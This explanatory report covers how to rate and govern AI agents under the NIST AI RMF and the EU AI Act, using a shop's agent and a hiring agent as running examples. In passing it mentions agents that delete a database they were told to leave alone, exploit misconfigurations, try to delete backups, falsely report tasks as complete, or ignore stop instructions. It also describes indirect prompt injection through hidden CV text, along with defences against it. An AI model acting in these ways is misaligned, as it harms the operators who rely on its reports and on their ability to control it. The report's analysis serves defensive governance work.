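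After treatment, three risks are low, with an average loss of €1,000 a year each, and the checkout failures remain medium at €10,000. NIST defines residual risk as the risk remaining after treatment, but Manage 1.4 defines it as the sum of all unmitigated risks, which is a useful reminder to add them up. The total here is €13,000 a year, within the shop's tolerance of €20,000. One more risk the size of the checkout failures would take the total above that tolerance, even though no single risk would be worse than medium.

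The sum can include only financial losses, so the shop should describe any remaining harm to people in words next to the total. Manage 1.4 requires the organisation to document residual risks both to those who acquire the system and to its end users, so a firm that sold this agent to other shops should tell them which risks it had accepted on their behalf.

NIST doesn't explain how to turn several risks into one label for the whole agent. The simplest rule is to use the highest remaining level, which makes the shop's agent medium risk. The shop should record the conditions the rating depends on with the label, because the rating no longer holds if an engineer gives the agent access to the real customer database for an urgent repair and forgets to revoke it.

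Larger organisations will want to compare the agent's risks with their other risks. NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) announces draft guidance that puts AI risks in the same portfolio as cybersecurity, privacy and supply chain risks. The guidance expresses them in financial, mission and reputational terms so that executives can compare them with non-technical risks. This could help a finance director choose between spending on a safer agent and spending on a new fire alarm, but it also makes it easier to overlook harm outside the company.

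### Where autonomy fits in

The steps above do not score an agent's autonomy. The AI RMF describes ways of using AI systems that range from fully manual to fully autonomous, but it assigns no risk level to any of them.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), an American bank regulator, has written a framework for its examiners that includes a method for sorting AI agents into risk tiers. The classification may be based on the potential consequences, the transfer of agency and the degree of human oversight, rather than on the system's technical sophistication. A simple rules-based agent with authority to initiate transactions could therefore be a greater risk than an advanced model that only helps to draft internal documents.

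The OCC's method is illustrative, and examiners apply it with judgement. It keeps AI within a bank's existing risk categories, such as credit and operational risk, and does not require a separate appetite for AI risk. Its three factors would still be helpful outside banking. If the clothes shop let its agent suggest price changes but not make them, the risk would be much smaller even though the model would be equally sophisticated.

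Other organisations can build such factors into a profile, which applies the AI RMF to a particular setting or technology. NIST prescribes no template for profiles. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley have published one for agentic AI that adds levels of autonomy to the framework. It has no more legal force than the framework, but a company that runs many agents can use it to give its teams a common vocabulary.

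An organisation that uses autonomy levels should avoid counting autonomy twice. In the pricing example, the lack of supervision already increases the magnitude, because nobody notices the mistake until the end of the weekend. Multiplying the result by an extra score for autonomy would exaggerate the risk. It seems better to use the autonomy level to decide how thoroughly to assess an agent, and to account for the effects of autonomy in the likelihood and magnitude of each impact.

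Some American government documents also refer to "high-impact" AI, a category defined by the White House Office of Management and Budget, not NIST. The office's memorandum M-25-21, of April 2025, applies it to federal agencies' own use of AI when a system's output is a principal basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. This is closer to the AI Act's approach than to NIST's, because the government has decided in advance which uses need extra care. A private company doesn't need the category to rate its own agent, but may well encounter it when selling to a federal agency.

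### What NIST has added for agents

NIST's newer publications can improve the estimates, but none of them provides a rating. The oldest is a profile for generative AI, which NIST released in 2024, according to the security news site Cybersecurity Dive. The profile proposes actions that organisations can match to their own goals and priorities (NIST, 2025). It helps with risks from the model inside an agent, such as false statements in its output, but it came before NIST's main work on agents. NIST began an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026, and companies can use its results only as the standards appear.

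NIST also plans security control overlays for agents. An overlay selects controls from NIST's catalogue of security controls for computer systems and adapts them to a particular kind of system. Slides from NIST (2026) give four steps: identify the use, assess its cybersecurity risks, tailor the controls to those risks, and look for gaps. However, the overlay NIST reported progress on in May was for predictive AI, which forecasts or classifies and doesn't act on its own. An organisation with an agent can follow the same four steps now, but has to choose the controls itself.

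The most detailed guidance came in October 2026. By then, US agencies had begun to write "super intelligence" (SI) instead of "AI". The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026) had ordered the change in September, but *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found that some agencies still used the old term. According to the OCC, the new term refers to the technologies that "artificial intelligence" covered before, along with their promise and potential, so the guidance is not limited to superhuman machines.

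#### The October practices

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), joint guidance from NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, defines agents as systems that take in information from their surroundings and "autonomously execute actions in service of a specified goal". This is very close to the European Commission's description, so an organisation can describe its agent once for both frameworks.

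The guidance contains ten voluntary practices in five stages, from preparation to reporting. The agencies wrote it mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with limited supervision, but say it may also apply to those who deploy such agents. Three parts of it are directly relevant to rating an agent.

An agent causes a control incident when it takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator has set, whether or not anyone outside the organisation is harmed. If the shop tells its agent to leave the order database alone and the agent deletes it to free up disk space, that is a control incident. If the agent leaks addresses because an attacker planted instructions in a bug report, that is not a control incident, because the agencies count the attacker's instructions as instructions. The shop has to rate both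 kinds of event, so a list of control incidents would not cover all its risks.

The guidance also defines a near-miss, an event that did not become a control incident but presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Near-misses are useful because serious incidents are too rare to count. Suppose the separate account blocks the agent's attempts to delete the shop's backups four times in six months. At that rate the agent will make 80 attempts in ten years, so the barrier must stop 79 of them for the shop's estimate of one deletion a decade to hold. The shop should test whether the barrier is that reliable.

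Finally, the agencies advise organisations to expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities frequently. This should change some likelihood estimates. A forgotten password in an old file may have been a small risk when only a curious employee could find it, but an agent that searches every file for a way to finish its task is much more likely to use it.

The practices are the most specific American guidance on agents. They call for criteria and severity scores for incidents and near-misses, but for now they also leave each organisation to set its own. The agencies list severity scores among the areas for future work.

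#### Attacks and incident management

A team can take its list of attacks from a November draft, which NIST (2026) describes as a taxonomy of attacks on agentic systems and ways to mitigate them. The draft is arranged by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge and by the stage of the system's life, and is open for comment until 18 December. It doesn't estimate how likely each attack is for a particular shop or hospital, but a team can go through the categories and ask which attacks could reach its agent. This is much better than relying on the attacks the team happens to have read about.

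NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) reports on a May meeting of more than 400 participants. It identifies areas for further work, including sharing information about incidents and clarifying what developers, deployers and users should each do. Better sharing would help with Map 5.1, since public incident reports are one of the few ways a small company can learn how often other people's agents fail.

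### The draft successor

NIST published the draft AI RMF 2.0 on 9 December 2026. It still has 72 smaller outcomes, gHale reports, so an organisation should be able to keep a rating based on the 2023 version. The draft adds a focus on agentic and generative systems, clarifies organisations' roles and activities in managing AI risk, links the functions more closely to the stages of a system's life, and puts more emphasis on risk management as a way to obtain AI's benefits.

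Nothing in gHale's account suggests that NIST has introduced fixed risk levels or a score for autonomy. An organisation should check the draft for both before revising its method, and check again when the final text appears. NIST is accepting comments until 8 February 2027, so an organisation that has struggled to compare its suppliers' ratings could ask for a common severity scale.

Some of the changes have a political origin. NIST notes that the White House, in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, told it to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. In the 2023 version, diversity is the subject of Govern 3 and also appears in Map 1.2, so those are good places to compare the two texts. The risks would remain even if the list of prompts were shorter. If the clothes shop lets its agent write product descriptions, the agent could still tell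 customers that a polyester coat is wool, and the shop would still have to estimate how often that would happen and what the consequences would be.

Until NIST adopts the new version, the sensible course is to rate agents with the 2023 text, record the version used, and consider the October practices where they fit.

### Is NIST too slow for agents?

People complain that NIST moves too slowly, and it is easy to see why. Almost four years passed between the AI RMF and its draft successor, and in that time agents went from experiments to ordinary business software. NIST did not ask the public how to secure them until January 2026. The Technology Policy Institute (2026) summarized the replies and found a consensus that NIST's digital identity guidelines are the right foundation but incomplete for agents. Respondents wanted each agent to have its own verifiable credentials and limited authority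 that a system could revoke at machine speed. A company that connected an agent to its payment system last year had to work this out without an agreed standard.

However, NIST had promised a formal review of the framework no later than 2028, so the draft is ahead of schedule. NIST also picked up its pace in the autumn of 2026, releasing the incident practices in October, the draft on attacks in November and the new framework in December. The delay also affects the rating method less than the technical guidance. Estimating how likely and how severe a harm would be works for an agent as it did for a credit-scoring model, whereas security controls written for software that acts only on a human's command can be badly out of date.

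The complaint is therefore strongest for small organisations. A large bank can design its own controls and hire people to attack its agents, but a shop with twelve employees needs controls it can copy. Such a shop should not wait for the overlays, because giving the agent fewer permissions, keeping the backups out of its reach and recording its near-misses will reduce the risk under any version of the framework.

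Parnes (2026) raises another objection in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, arguing that the new guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. The October practices do include a channel for affected outsiders to report incidents and a stage for coordinating with them. But the practices are voluntary, so a company cannot count on either if someone else's agent damages its systems. It should therefore include other people's agents among the risks it rates, even if it has none of its own.

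## Meeting the EU requirements for a high-risk agent

If an agent is high-risk and no exemption applies, its provider must design it to meet the requirements in Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act, demonstrate that it does, and keep checking while customers use it. These requirements apply to high-risk AI systems of every kind, but most are harder to meet for an agent because it chooses its own steps and can change things outside itself. Under Article 8, the provider takes the system's intended purpose and the state of the art into account, so the required safeguards can differ between high-risk agents.

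The hiring agent described earlier shows the difficulties. It collects applications, scores applicants, makes a shortlist and books interviews. Suppose a small software firm sells the agent, which uses another company's general-purpose AI model.

### Risk management

Article 9 requires a risk management process throughout the system's life. The provider identifies the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when customers use the agent as intended, estimates them for that use and for foreseeable misuse, and adopts measures against them. It then reassesses the risks as data from actual use comes in. The process covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design or through technical information, so the firm does not have to eliminate prejudice among its customers' managers.

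An organisation that already rates its agents by NIST's method will recognise much of this. Like NIST's framework, Article 9 doesn't set a numerical limit on acceptable risk. It requires only that the remaining risk from each hazard, and from the system overall, "is judged to be acceptable". But the organisation can't rely on a rating based on its own financial losses, because wrongly rejecting a job applicant may cost it almost nothing.

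The provider must reduce risks through design, as far as is technically feasible, before it relies on controls, information or training. If the agent might send rejection letters on its own, for example, the provider should remove the agent's ability to send them and treat a warning in the manual as a last resort.

An agent is harder to test than most software. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) points out that the same agent can take different steps on different runs of the same task. One successful run therefore proves little. The provider has to test before release, against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it has set in advance. For example, the firm could run 200 test applications ten times each and require that an applicant's score, out of 100, vary by no more than five points in 95% of cases. If its customers recruit apprentices, it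 also has to consider whether the agent could harm people under 18.

### Data governance

Under Article 10, the data used to train, validate and test a system must be relevant, sufficiently representative of the people concerned, and as complete and free of errors as possible. It must also suit the setting where people will use the system. An agent tested only on job applications to Dublin banks may do badly with applications to Polish warehouses. The provider must look for biases that could lead to discrimination and take measures against them. Article 4a of the amended Act has separate rules for cases where this work requires sensitive data, such as applicants' ethnic origin.

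The firm never saw the data its model was trained on. The model's developer has to supply technical documentation, and Nannini and colleagues expect the agent's provider to obtain it and include the model's known limitations in its own risk management. That documentation is unlikely to show whether the model learned to undervalue nurses who trained abroad. The firm has full control only over its own data, so its test set is probably the best way to find out. The firm could include pairs of applications that are identical except for the applicant's name, or a gap for parental leave, and check whether they get different scores.

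An agent also acquires data while it runs. Article 10 covers the data sets used in development, but not a web page that the agent reads about an applicant, which can affect her score just as much. Other rules cover part of this gap. Nannini and colleagues report guidance from the Spanish data protection authority that an agent's memory should keep users and purposes separate, have strict retention periods and allow erasure. Article 15 requires providers of systems that keep learning after release to deal with feedback loops. Such a loop could arise if the agent remembered which applicants recruiters chose from its shortlists and began to favour similar people.

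### Documentation and logs

The provider must draw up technical documentation before release, keep it up to date, and keep it available to the authorities for ten years. Small and medium-sized companies may use a simplified form, which the Commission has to create.

For ordinary software, the documentation can describe a particular version of the code. An agent's behaviour also depends on its tools, memory and the rules it runs under, all of which can change while the code stays the same, so the documentation may become out of date. Nannini and colleagues therefore want providers to treat this running state as "versioned architecture", with dated snapshots.

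Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after release, and supervise it in use. The provider must generally keep any logs under its control for at least six months.

Suppose an applicant asks why she did not get an interview. A log containing only the final shortlist can't answer her. The firm needs a record of each tool call, with its result and an identifier that links the work of all the sub-agents:

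```
Task 5581, application 212, model version 4.1, memory snapshot 87
09:14:02  collector      open CV                     2 pages
09:14:05  collector      extract dates of last job   2019 to 2020
09:14:09  assessor       score experience            31 out of 100
09:14:10  orchestrator   compile shortlist           212 not included
```

Her CV lists the dates as 2019 to 2026, so the collector made the first mistake and the assessor worked from it. Without the second line, the firm might have spent weeks looking for a fault in the scoring.

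Wherever possible, the firm should base its log on the tools' records rather than the agent's own reports. Nannini and colleagues cite an experiment by Shapira and colleagues in which agents reported completing tasks that the state of the system showed were incomplete. If the scheduler reports that it has invited an applicant, the firm should check the mail server's record. The log should also show whether a person or the agent started each action, since a recruiter and an agent may use the same account.

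### Instructions for deployers

Article 13 requires the provider to give deployers enough information to interpret the system's output and use it properly. The instructions for use must state the system's intended purpose, its expected accuracy, the circumstances that could affect that accuracy, and known or foreseeable risks. They must also cover human oversight measures, any changes planned at the time of the initial assessment and, where relevant, how to collect and read the logs.

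Customers often complete an agent system by connecting the agent to other software. The firm may have tested its agent with only one applicant database and one calendar, so its test results may not hold for others. It should therefore name the tools and permissions its results depend on. It should also explain how to interpret the agent's scores. A recruiter who sees 72 for one applicant and 70 for another may assume the first is better, even though the agent's scores vary by five points from run to run.

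### Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. The Act sets no minimum figure, but the provider must declare the system's accuracy and how it was measured.

Accuracy on single steps can overstate how reliably an agent completes whole tasks. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it completes a 20-step task without error only about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰). The firm should report accuracy for whole tasks, such as the share of applications that the agent processes correctly from start to finish.

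Robustness concerns errors and faults, including those in the software around the agent. If the calendar service fails to respond, the scheduler might try again and book the same applicant twice. The provider can design the tool to recognise a repeated request, or have the agent stop after a failed attempt and alert a recruiter.

#### Instructions hidden in what the agent reads

An applicant could add white text on a white background to her CV, telling the agent to give her the highest score. The recruiter would not see the text, but the model would read it and might follow it. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. Article 15(5) requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their outputs, and its examples include inputs designed to make a model make a mistake.

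Nannini and colleagues want the main defence to be in the interface between the model and its tools. The agent should never have more rights than the person who gave it the task, should receive credentials only for its next action, and should lose permissions when it handles untrusted material. These limits would stop a malicious CV from making the agent email the whole applicant database to a stranger.

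They would not stop the hidden line from raising the applicant's score, because scoring is the agent's job. A survey by Kim and colleagues, which Nannini and colleagues cite, found that existing defences do not prevent attacks that use only the permissions an agent legitimately has. The firm could reduce the problem by giving the assessor only text visible to a human reader and testing it with CVs that contain planted instructions.

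In its guidance, the Spanish authority also recommends human oversight for any agent that processes untrusted input, has access to sensitive data and takes autonomous action that affects people. The hiring agent would do all three if it read CVs, searched the applicant database and sent rejections by itself.

Under Article 42(3) of the AI Act, a high-risk system that is within the scope of the Cyber Resilience Act and meets the relevant conditions is deemed to comply with the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. An agent that customers use purely as a web service may be outside that scope. The standards supporting the Cyber Resilience Act are also at an early stage. The European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* dates the first to 18 November 2026. According to Nannini and colleagues, the general standards planned under that law cover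 conventional weaknesses, such as poor authentication, but not prompt injection. A provider that relies on Article 42(3) should still run the tests with planted instructions, because a legally compliant agent may still follow them.

### Quality management

Article 17 requires the agent's provider to have written policies and procedures for design, testing, data, risk management, monitoring, incident reporting and record-keeping, and to assign responsibility for them. A small firm can have simpler policies and procedures than a large one, as long as the agent meets the same level of protection.

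For an agent, the procedure for changes is especially important. It should specify who may add a tool, who approves a new version of the model and which tests the agent must pass first. Article 17 also mentions security of supply, which matters to a firm whose product would stop working if another company retired the model it runs on.

Quality management is the only area with a finished harmonised standard, EN 18286. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), an announcement from the European standards bodies, describes it as requirements and guidance for providers in any sector. According to Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks regulation, the bodies adopted the standard on 12 July 2026, and it took legal effect on 14 October, when the EU's *Official Journal* published the Commission's decision.

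Many companies already have a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI. Nannini and colleagues consider the standard unsuitable as a substitute for Article 17 of the AI Act, because it deals with risks to the organisation, whereas the Act is concerned with risks to people outside it. A certified company can reuse some of its procedures, but should not assume that the certificate covers Article 17.

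### What a presumption of conformity provides

Under Article 40, following a harmonised standard creates a presumption of conformity only once the standard's reference has been published in the *Official Journal*. Suppose an authority doubts that the hiring agent's logs are detailed enough. If there were such a standard for logging and the firm had followed it, the authority would have to explain why that was insufficient. Without one, the firm has to justify its choices from the general wording of Article 12.

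EN 18286 covers only quality management, so it cannot provide a presumption that the agent scores applicants accurately. The Act is unclear even on quality management. Article 40(1) attaches the presumption to the requirements in Section 2 of the relevant chapter, but Article 17, which covers quality management, is in Section 3. The amended Article 40(2) refers to a presumption for both sections, so the legislators probably meant to include quality management.

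The other planned standards cover risk management, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, data sets, bias and cybersecurity. All were still in development in October 2026, according to the European Parliament. The standards also depend on one another. A provider that follows EN 18286 has to identify the requirements that apply to its agent and choose how to meet each one, but most of those requirements have no finished standard yet.

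A provider may sell a high-risk agent without following any standard, but it must then describe its own means of compliance in its quality management system and accept that an authority may disagree. This burdens a small firm more than a large one with its own lawyers. Nannini and colleagues note that most of the draft standards were confidential when they wrote, so a firm outside the committees could not easily prepare. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports a request on 27 November for the Commission to make the standard-setting process more open.

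A finished standard doesn't help immediately. The European Ombudsman explains that the Commission reviews it before publishing its reference. EN 18286 took about three months from adoption to publication. At that pace, a standard adopted after August 2027 would come too late for the Annex III duties, which start that December.

The Commission could fill the gaps with common specifications, which provide the same presumption. One condition for this appears to be met, because the standards bodies have missed their deadlines. But the Commission would also have to expect no reference to a suitable standard to be published within a reasonable period.

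### Conformity assessment and registration

The provider must complete the conformity assessment before release. For most Annex III uses, it does this itself. The main exceptions in Osborne Clarke's text of the Act concern biometrics and regulated products:

| High-risk system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Annex III, areas 2 to 8, including employment and credit | The provider |
| Biometrics, if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
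| Other biometric systems | A notified body, or the market surveillance authority if the system is for the police, immigration or asylum authorities, or EU institutions |
| Products under Section A of Annex I, even if Annex III also lists the use | Whoever the product's own law requires |

The firm can therefore assess its hiring agent itself. But a call-centre agent that infers anger from customers' voices falls under biometrics, so its provider will need a notified body to approve it until the necessary standards are available.

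Self-assessment has a weakness, since the firm judges a product it wants to sell. Authorities can demand the documentation and any logs under the firm's control, but they will usually do so only after release. The Commission can extend outside assessment to other Annex III areas if self-assessment proves ineffective, but it would have to consider whether there are enough notified bodies to do the work.

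After a successful assessment, the provider signs an EU declaration of conformity and takes responsibility for the agent's compliance. It adds the CE marking, which for software can be a digital mark in the interface. It then registers itself and the agent in the EU database, or in a national register if the agent is for critical infrastructure.

### Monitoring after release

Article 72 requires the provider to have a post-market monitoring system. The Act defines this as everything a provider does to collect and review experience of its AI systems in use, so that it can identify when to take corrective or preventive action. If the provider has reason to think the agent no longer complies, it must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the agent, and inform its distributors and customers.

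Complaints are a poor source of evidence about a hiring agent, since applicants rarely know why they were rejected. Customers' data is better but hard to interpret. If the average score falls in March, the agent may have changed, or the applicants may have been weaker. The firm can tell which happened by running the same set of test applications every week. If their scores change by more than their usual variation, the agent has changed.

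### When a change requires a new assessment

A provider must repeat the conformity assessment after a substantial modification, even if only existing customers will use the modified agent. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance or alters the intended purpose it was assessed for. A customer who makes such a modification can become the provider under Article 25.

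Applied to the hiring agent, the definition gives roughly these results:

| Change | New assessment? |
|---|---|
| The agent chooses a different tool from its documented list | No, if the provider tested and documented this behaviour |
| The provider replaces the calendar with a similar one | Probably not, if permissions and test results stay the same |
| The provider adds a tool that searches social media for applicants | Almost certainly, unless the first assessment covered it |
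| The model starts to learn from recruiters' decisions | Yes, if this affects compliance and the provider did not plan for it |
| The provider replaces the underlying model | Usually, unless the first assessment covered the replacement |
| The agent's accumulated memory gradually changes its scores | Yes, if the change was unforeseen and affects compliance, but the provider may not notice it |

#### New tools

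A new tool can affect several requirements at once, even if the firm hasn't changed the model. The social media tool would bring in new personal data, give attackers another place to hide instructions, and perhaps reveal an applicant's religion or pregnancy. A provider that expects to add tools can describe the permitted kinds in its first assessment, along with their permissions and the tests each must pass. A statement such as "We may add further tools" would be too vague, because nobody could have assessed the effects of those tools.

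#### A replaced model

The definition doesn't mention models, so a provider has to apply its general terms. Replacing the model can change the agent's accuracy, biases and response to hidden instructions, so the original test results no longer show that the agent complies. A higher score on public benchmarks doesn't show this either, because the new model may still treat career breaks differently.

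A provider could plan for a replacement model by setting out tests and thresholds in its initial assessment. For systems that continue to learn, the Act does not count changes as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and documented them. It is less clear how far a provider can plan for a model that does not yet exist, so the cautious course is to repeat the assessment. The firm should also use a fixed version of the model, because a supplier that updates it without notice could change how the hiring agent behaves.

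Nannini and colleagues report that, under the Commission's non-binding guidelines, a company becomes the provider of a general-purpose AI model by fine-tuning only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. The firm will hardly come near that threshold, but even a small amount of fine-tuning could substantially modify its agent.

#### Gradual change

The EU's older product rules assume that somebody changes a product at a definite moment. In its Blue Guide to those rules, the Commission treats a software change as substantial if it meets three conditions:

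1. The update changes the product's original functions, type or performance in a way that the initial risk assessment did not anticipate.
2. The nature of the hazard has changed, or the risk has increased.
3. Someone makes the modified product available or puts it into service.

An agent can change through its own memory without an update or new release to mark when it should be reassessed. Nannini and colleagues call this the deepest structural tension in the current framework. The AI Act partly addresses this by requiring a new assessment after a substantial modification, even if the provider does not distribute the modified system again. The provider still has to decide when many small changes add up to a substantial modification.

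### Can a drifting agent comply?

Nannini and colleagues distinguish three ways in which an agent's behaviour can change after release. Anticipated adaptation, such as choosing among documented tools, is part of the system the provider assessed. Continuous learning, which changes the model itself, may require a new assessment. The hardest case is emergent drift, in which the agent finds unexpected uses for its tools, extends its work beyond the documented tasks, or gradually changes its behaviour because of what it remembers.

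They conclude that providers cannot currently place high-risk agents with untraceable drift on the EU market. The provider must show that the agent remains accurate, robust and open to human oversight, and must keep suitable logs and monitor it after release. A provider that cannot detect whether the agent's behaviour has changed since it was assessed cannot show that these requirements are met, or tell whether the agent needs a new assessment.

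Nannini and colleagues' reasoning is largely sound, but in April 2026 they presented their conclusion as the current legal position, and the July amendment has since postponed the duties. Their conclusion now describes what a provider will have to be able to show when the duties begin to apply.

The Act is also more flexible than the argument suggests. Article 12 requires a level of traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose", and Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy. Neither requires a provider to detect every change, and no standard yet specifies how much undetected change is acceptable. An authority might reasonably regard an average shift of half a point in the hiring agent's scores as normal variation.

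Changes in an agent's behavior are hard to detect in small samples. Suppose the agent shortlisted 20% of applicants during its assessment and now shortlists 26%. Among 100 applicants, chance alone could easily produce this difference, because the standard error is four percentage points. Among 1,000, the standard error is about 1.3 points, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. A customer that hires ten people a year may never collect enough data to notice the change. The provider could notice it by combining data from many customers, unless their agents had drifted in different directions.

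For such monitoring, Nannini and colleagues recommend taking regular snapshots of the agent's tools, memory and rules, comparing results with the original ones, setting up automatic alerts, and writing a procedure for deciding whether a change is substantial. They cite research by Rath that measured several kinds of drift in multi-agent systems, but conclude that no published evaluation methods are yet adequate to demonstrate conformity for such systems.

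#### Policies that check each step

One way to reduce the problem is to check what the agent is about to do, however its behaviour has changed. Kaptein and colleagues propose policies that consider the agent's whole path, meaning the sequence of actions it has taken so far. In simplified form, each policy is a function:

```
probability of a violation =
    policy(agent, path so far, proposed action, state of the organisation)
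```

If the hiring agent is allowed to read applications and send emails, ordinary access control would permit both actions at any time. A path policy could permit an email about parking but block one to an outside address if the agent had just opened 300 applications. The check runs outside the agent, so the model's output cannot override it.

Kaptein and colleagues show by argument and example that some violations are visible only in a sequence of actions. They report no experiments and only assert that organisations can construct useful policies of this kind. They acknowledge that estimating the probability of a violation correctly is an open problem. Even with perfect estimates, if a policy allowed every action with a 1% chance of a violation, an agent taking 10,000 such actions a day would commit about 100 violations a day.

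Path policies would limit the damage from some kinds of drift and leave a useful record of each decision, but they are less suited to slow changes in judgement. If the assessor gradually began to give older applicants lower scores, it would still open each application, score it and return the result, so every path would look the same as before. A policy could detect the change only if it also had statistics from many applications. The framework also weighs completed tasks against harm to the organisation itself, such as legal claims and reputational damage, so a provider would have to add the applicants' rights explicitly to satisfy Article 9.

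#### Verifying the requirements one by one

In *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025) sort the Act's duties under eleven broad requirements and break these into specific checks. Some checks are controls, which examine the company's processes and safeguards, and others test how the system performs. Each check applies to the data, the model, the processes or the final product. Examples include confirming that the logs would reveal tampering, deliberately causing faults to see how the system recovers, and checking whether the system's confidence matches its performance.

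They illustrate the method with one high-risk system from the car industry. The example supports the claim that a provider can turn the Act's general wording into a list of checks, but it doesn't show that an agent with tools and a long memory would pass them. The drift check confirms that the provider monitors changes in the data and evaluates how the system behaves when they occur. But the hiring agent could receive the same kinds of application as before and score them differently because of what it has stored in memory. The provider would need an additional test for that and would have to choose the threshold itself.

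Both proposals suggest that a provider can avoid the problem Nannini and colleagues raise by limiting how much the agent can change, though neither refutes their argument. The hiring firm could use a fixed model and an approved list of tools, clear the agent's memory after each vacancy, and rerun its test applications every week. The agent would lose some of the adaptability that makes agents attractive, but a recruiter probably doesn't need an assessor whose preferences change over time. The objection is much harder to answer for an agent that finds new tools by itself and remembers everything for years.

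## Giving people authority over the agent

Even a stable agent makes mistakes, so somebody needs the power to correct or stop it. The AI Act requires this power for high-risk systems. The AI RMF is less prescriptive and recommends that each organisation define and document the role people will have. With one exception in the AI Act, neither text requires a person to approve an agent's actions before they take effect. Providers and deployers therefore have to decide when the agent must wait for approval, who can overrule it, and what that person needs to see.

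### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the AI Act requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, particularly those that remain after the provider has met the other requirements. It therefore supplements good design. If the firm selling the hiring agent knows that the collector misreads employment dates, it should fix the collector instead of relying on recruiters to notice the errors.

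Oversight must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. An agent that suggests interview questions needs less oversight than one that ranks applicants overnight. The provider can build oversight measures into the system where technically feasible, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. For example, the firm could make the agent hold each shortlist until a recruiter releases it, and instruct its customers to check a few applicants the agent left out.

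Osborne Clarke's text of Article 14(4) lists five abilities that the system must give its overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- They can understand its relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance.
- They can remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much.
- They can interpret its output correctly.
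- They can decide not to use it in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
- They can intervene in its operation, or bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure.

The abilities depend on one another. Suppose a recruiter can change any score the hiring agent gives, but sees only that an applicant got 31 out of 100 for experience. She has no reason to change it. If the screen also shows the applicant's CV next to the dates the agent recorded for their last job, 2019 to 2020, she can see that the job lasted until 2026 and correct the mistake.

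Stopping the agent safely also takes planning. If the recruiter stops it while it is inviting 60 people to interviews, the remaining invitations must stay unsent, and she needs to know who has already received one. The stop must also reach the sub-agents, because closing a chat window achieves little if the scheduler keeps running in the background. The safest control sits outside the model and cancels the agent's credentials, since a model may not follow an instruction to stop.

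#### The two-person rule

Remote biometric identification is the only use for which the EU AI Act requires people to approve an output in advance. Under Article 14(5), a deployer may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. If a stadium could lawfully use an agent to match visitors' faces with a list of banned fans, two employees would have to check a match before anyone turned the visitor away. Neither employee should see the other's answer before giving their own, because they might simply agree with it. Article 12 requires the system's logs to identify the people who verified the result.

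EU or national law can remove the two-person requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum on the grounds that it is disproportionate. This may help an understaffed border post, but it removes the second check in some of the places where a false match could do the most damage.

### Who oversees the agent

Article 26(2) requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. An intern who is allowed to stop the agent but expects a reprimand for doing so has little real authority. Support should presumably include time, because a recruiter who is named in the oversight plan but already has a full workload cannot also supervise an agent.

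Articles 14 and 26 both refer to natural persons. A company may use a second AI system to monitor the first and flag suspicious actions, but it must still assign oversight to a human.

Gardhouse and colleagues find the deployer's duties surprisingly limited. The provider has to design oversight measures and explain them, but in their reading the deployer does not clearly have to implement complex ones. The deployer does have to follow the instructions for use, appoint competent people, monitor the system and suspend its use if serious risks arise.

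The gap may be smaller than they suggest. The instructions for use must include the oversight measures, so a deployer that ignores those measures is not following the instructions. Article 26(3) also leaves deployers free to organise their resources "for the purpose of implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider", which assumes that they will implement those measures. Still, vague instructions would leave the deployer with vague duties. For example, "Ensure appropriate human supervision" is much weaker than "A recruiter must read at least 20 applications that the agent left off each shortlist".

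The GDPR gives rights to the person affected by a decision, whereas Article 14 of the AI Act gives powers to the overseer, who may never hear from that person. Article 22 of the GDPR allows solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on a person only if they are necessary for a contract with that person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. These rights apply whether or not the agent is high-risk, and they are already in force, unlike the Annex III oversight duties. The AI Act leaves them in place, so a provider that gives its overseer a stop button must still check whether its customers are making solely automated decisions.

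### What NIST asks for

NIST uses the term "human-AI configuration" for how people and a system share the work. Under Appendix C of the AI RMF, these configurations can range from fully manual to fully autonomous. A system may make decisions itself, leave them to a human expert, or give a human decision-maker an additional opinion. Some systems, such as models that improve video compression, may not need human oversight, while others may require it.

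Several outcomes in the framework turn this into practical work:

- Govern 3.2 calls for policies that define and distinguish people's roles and responsibilities in using and overseeing AI systems.
- Map 2.2 covers documentation of what the system does not know and how people may use and oversee its output.
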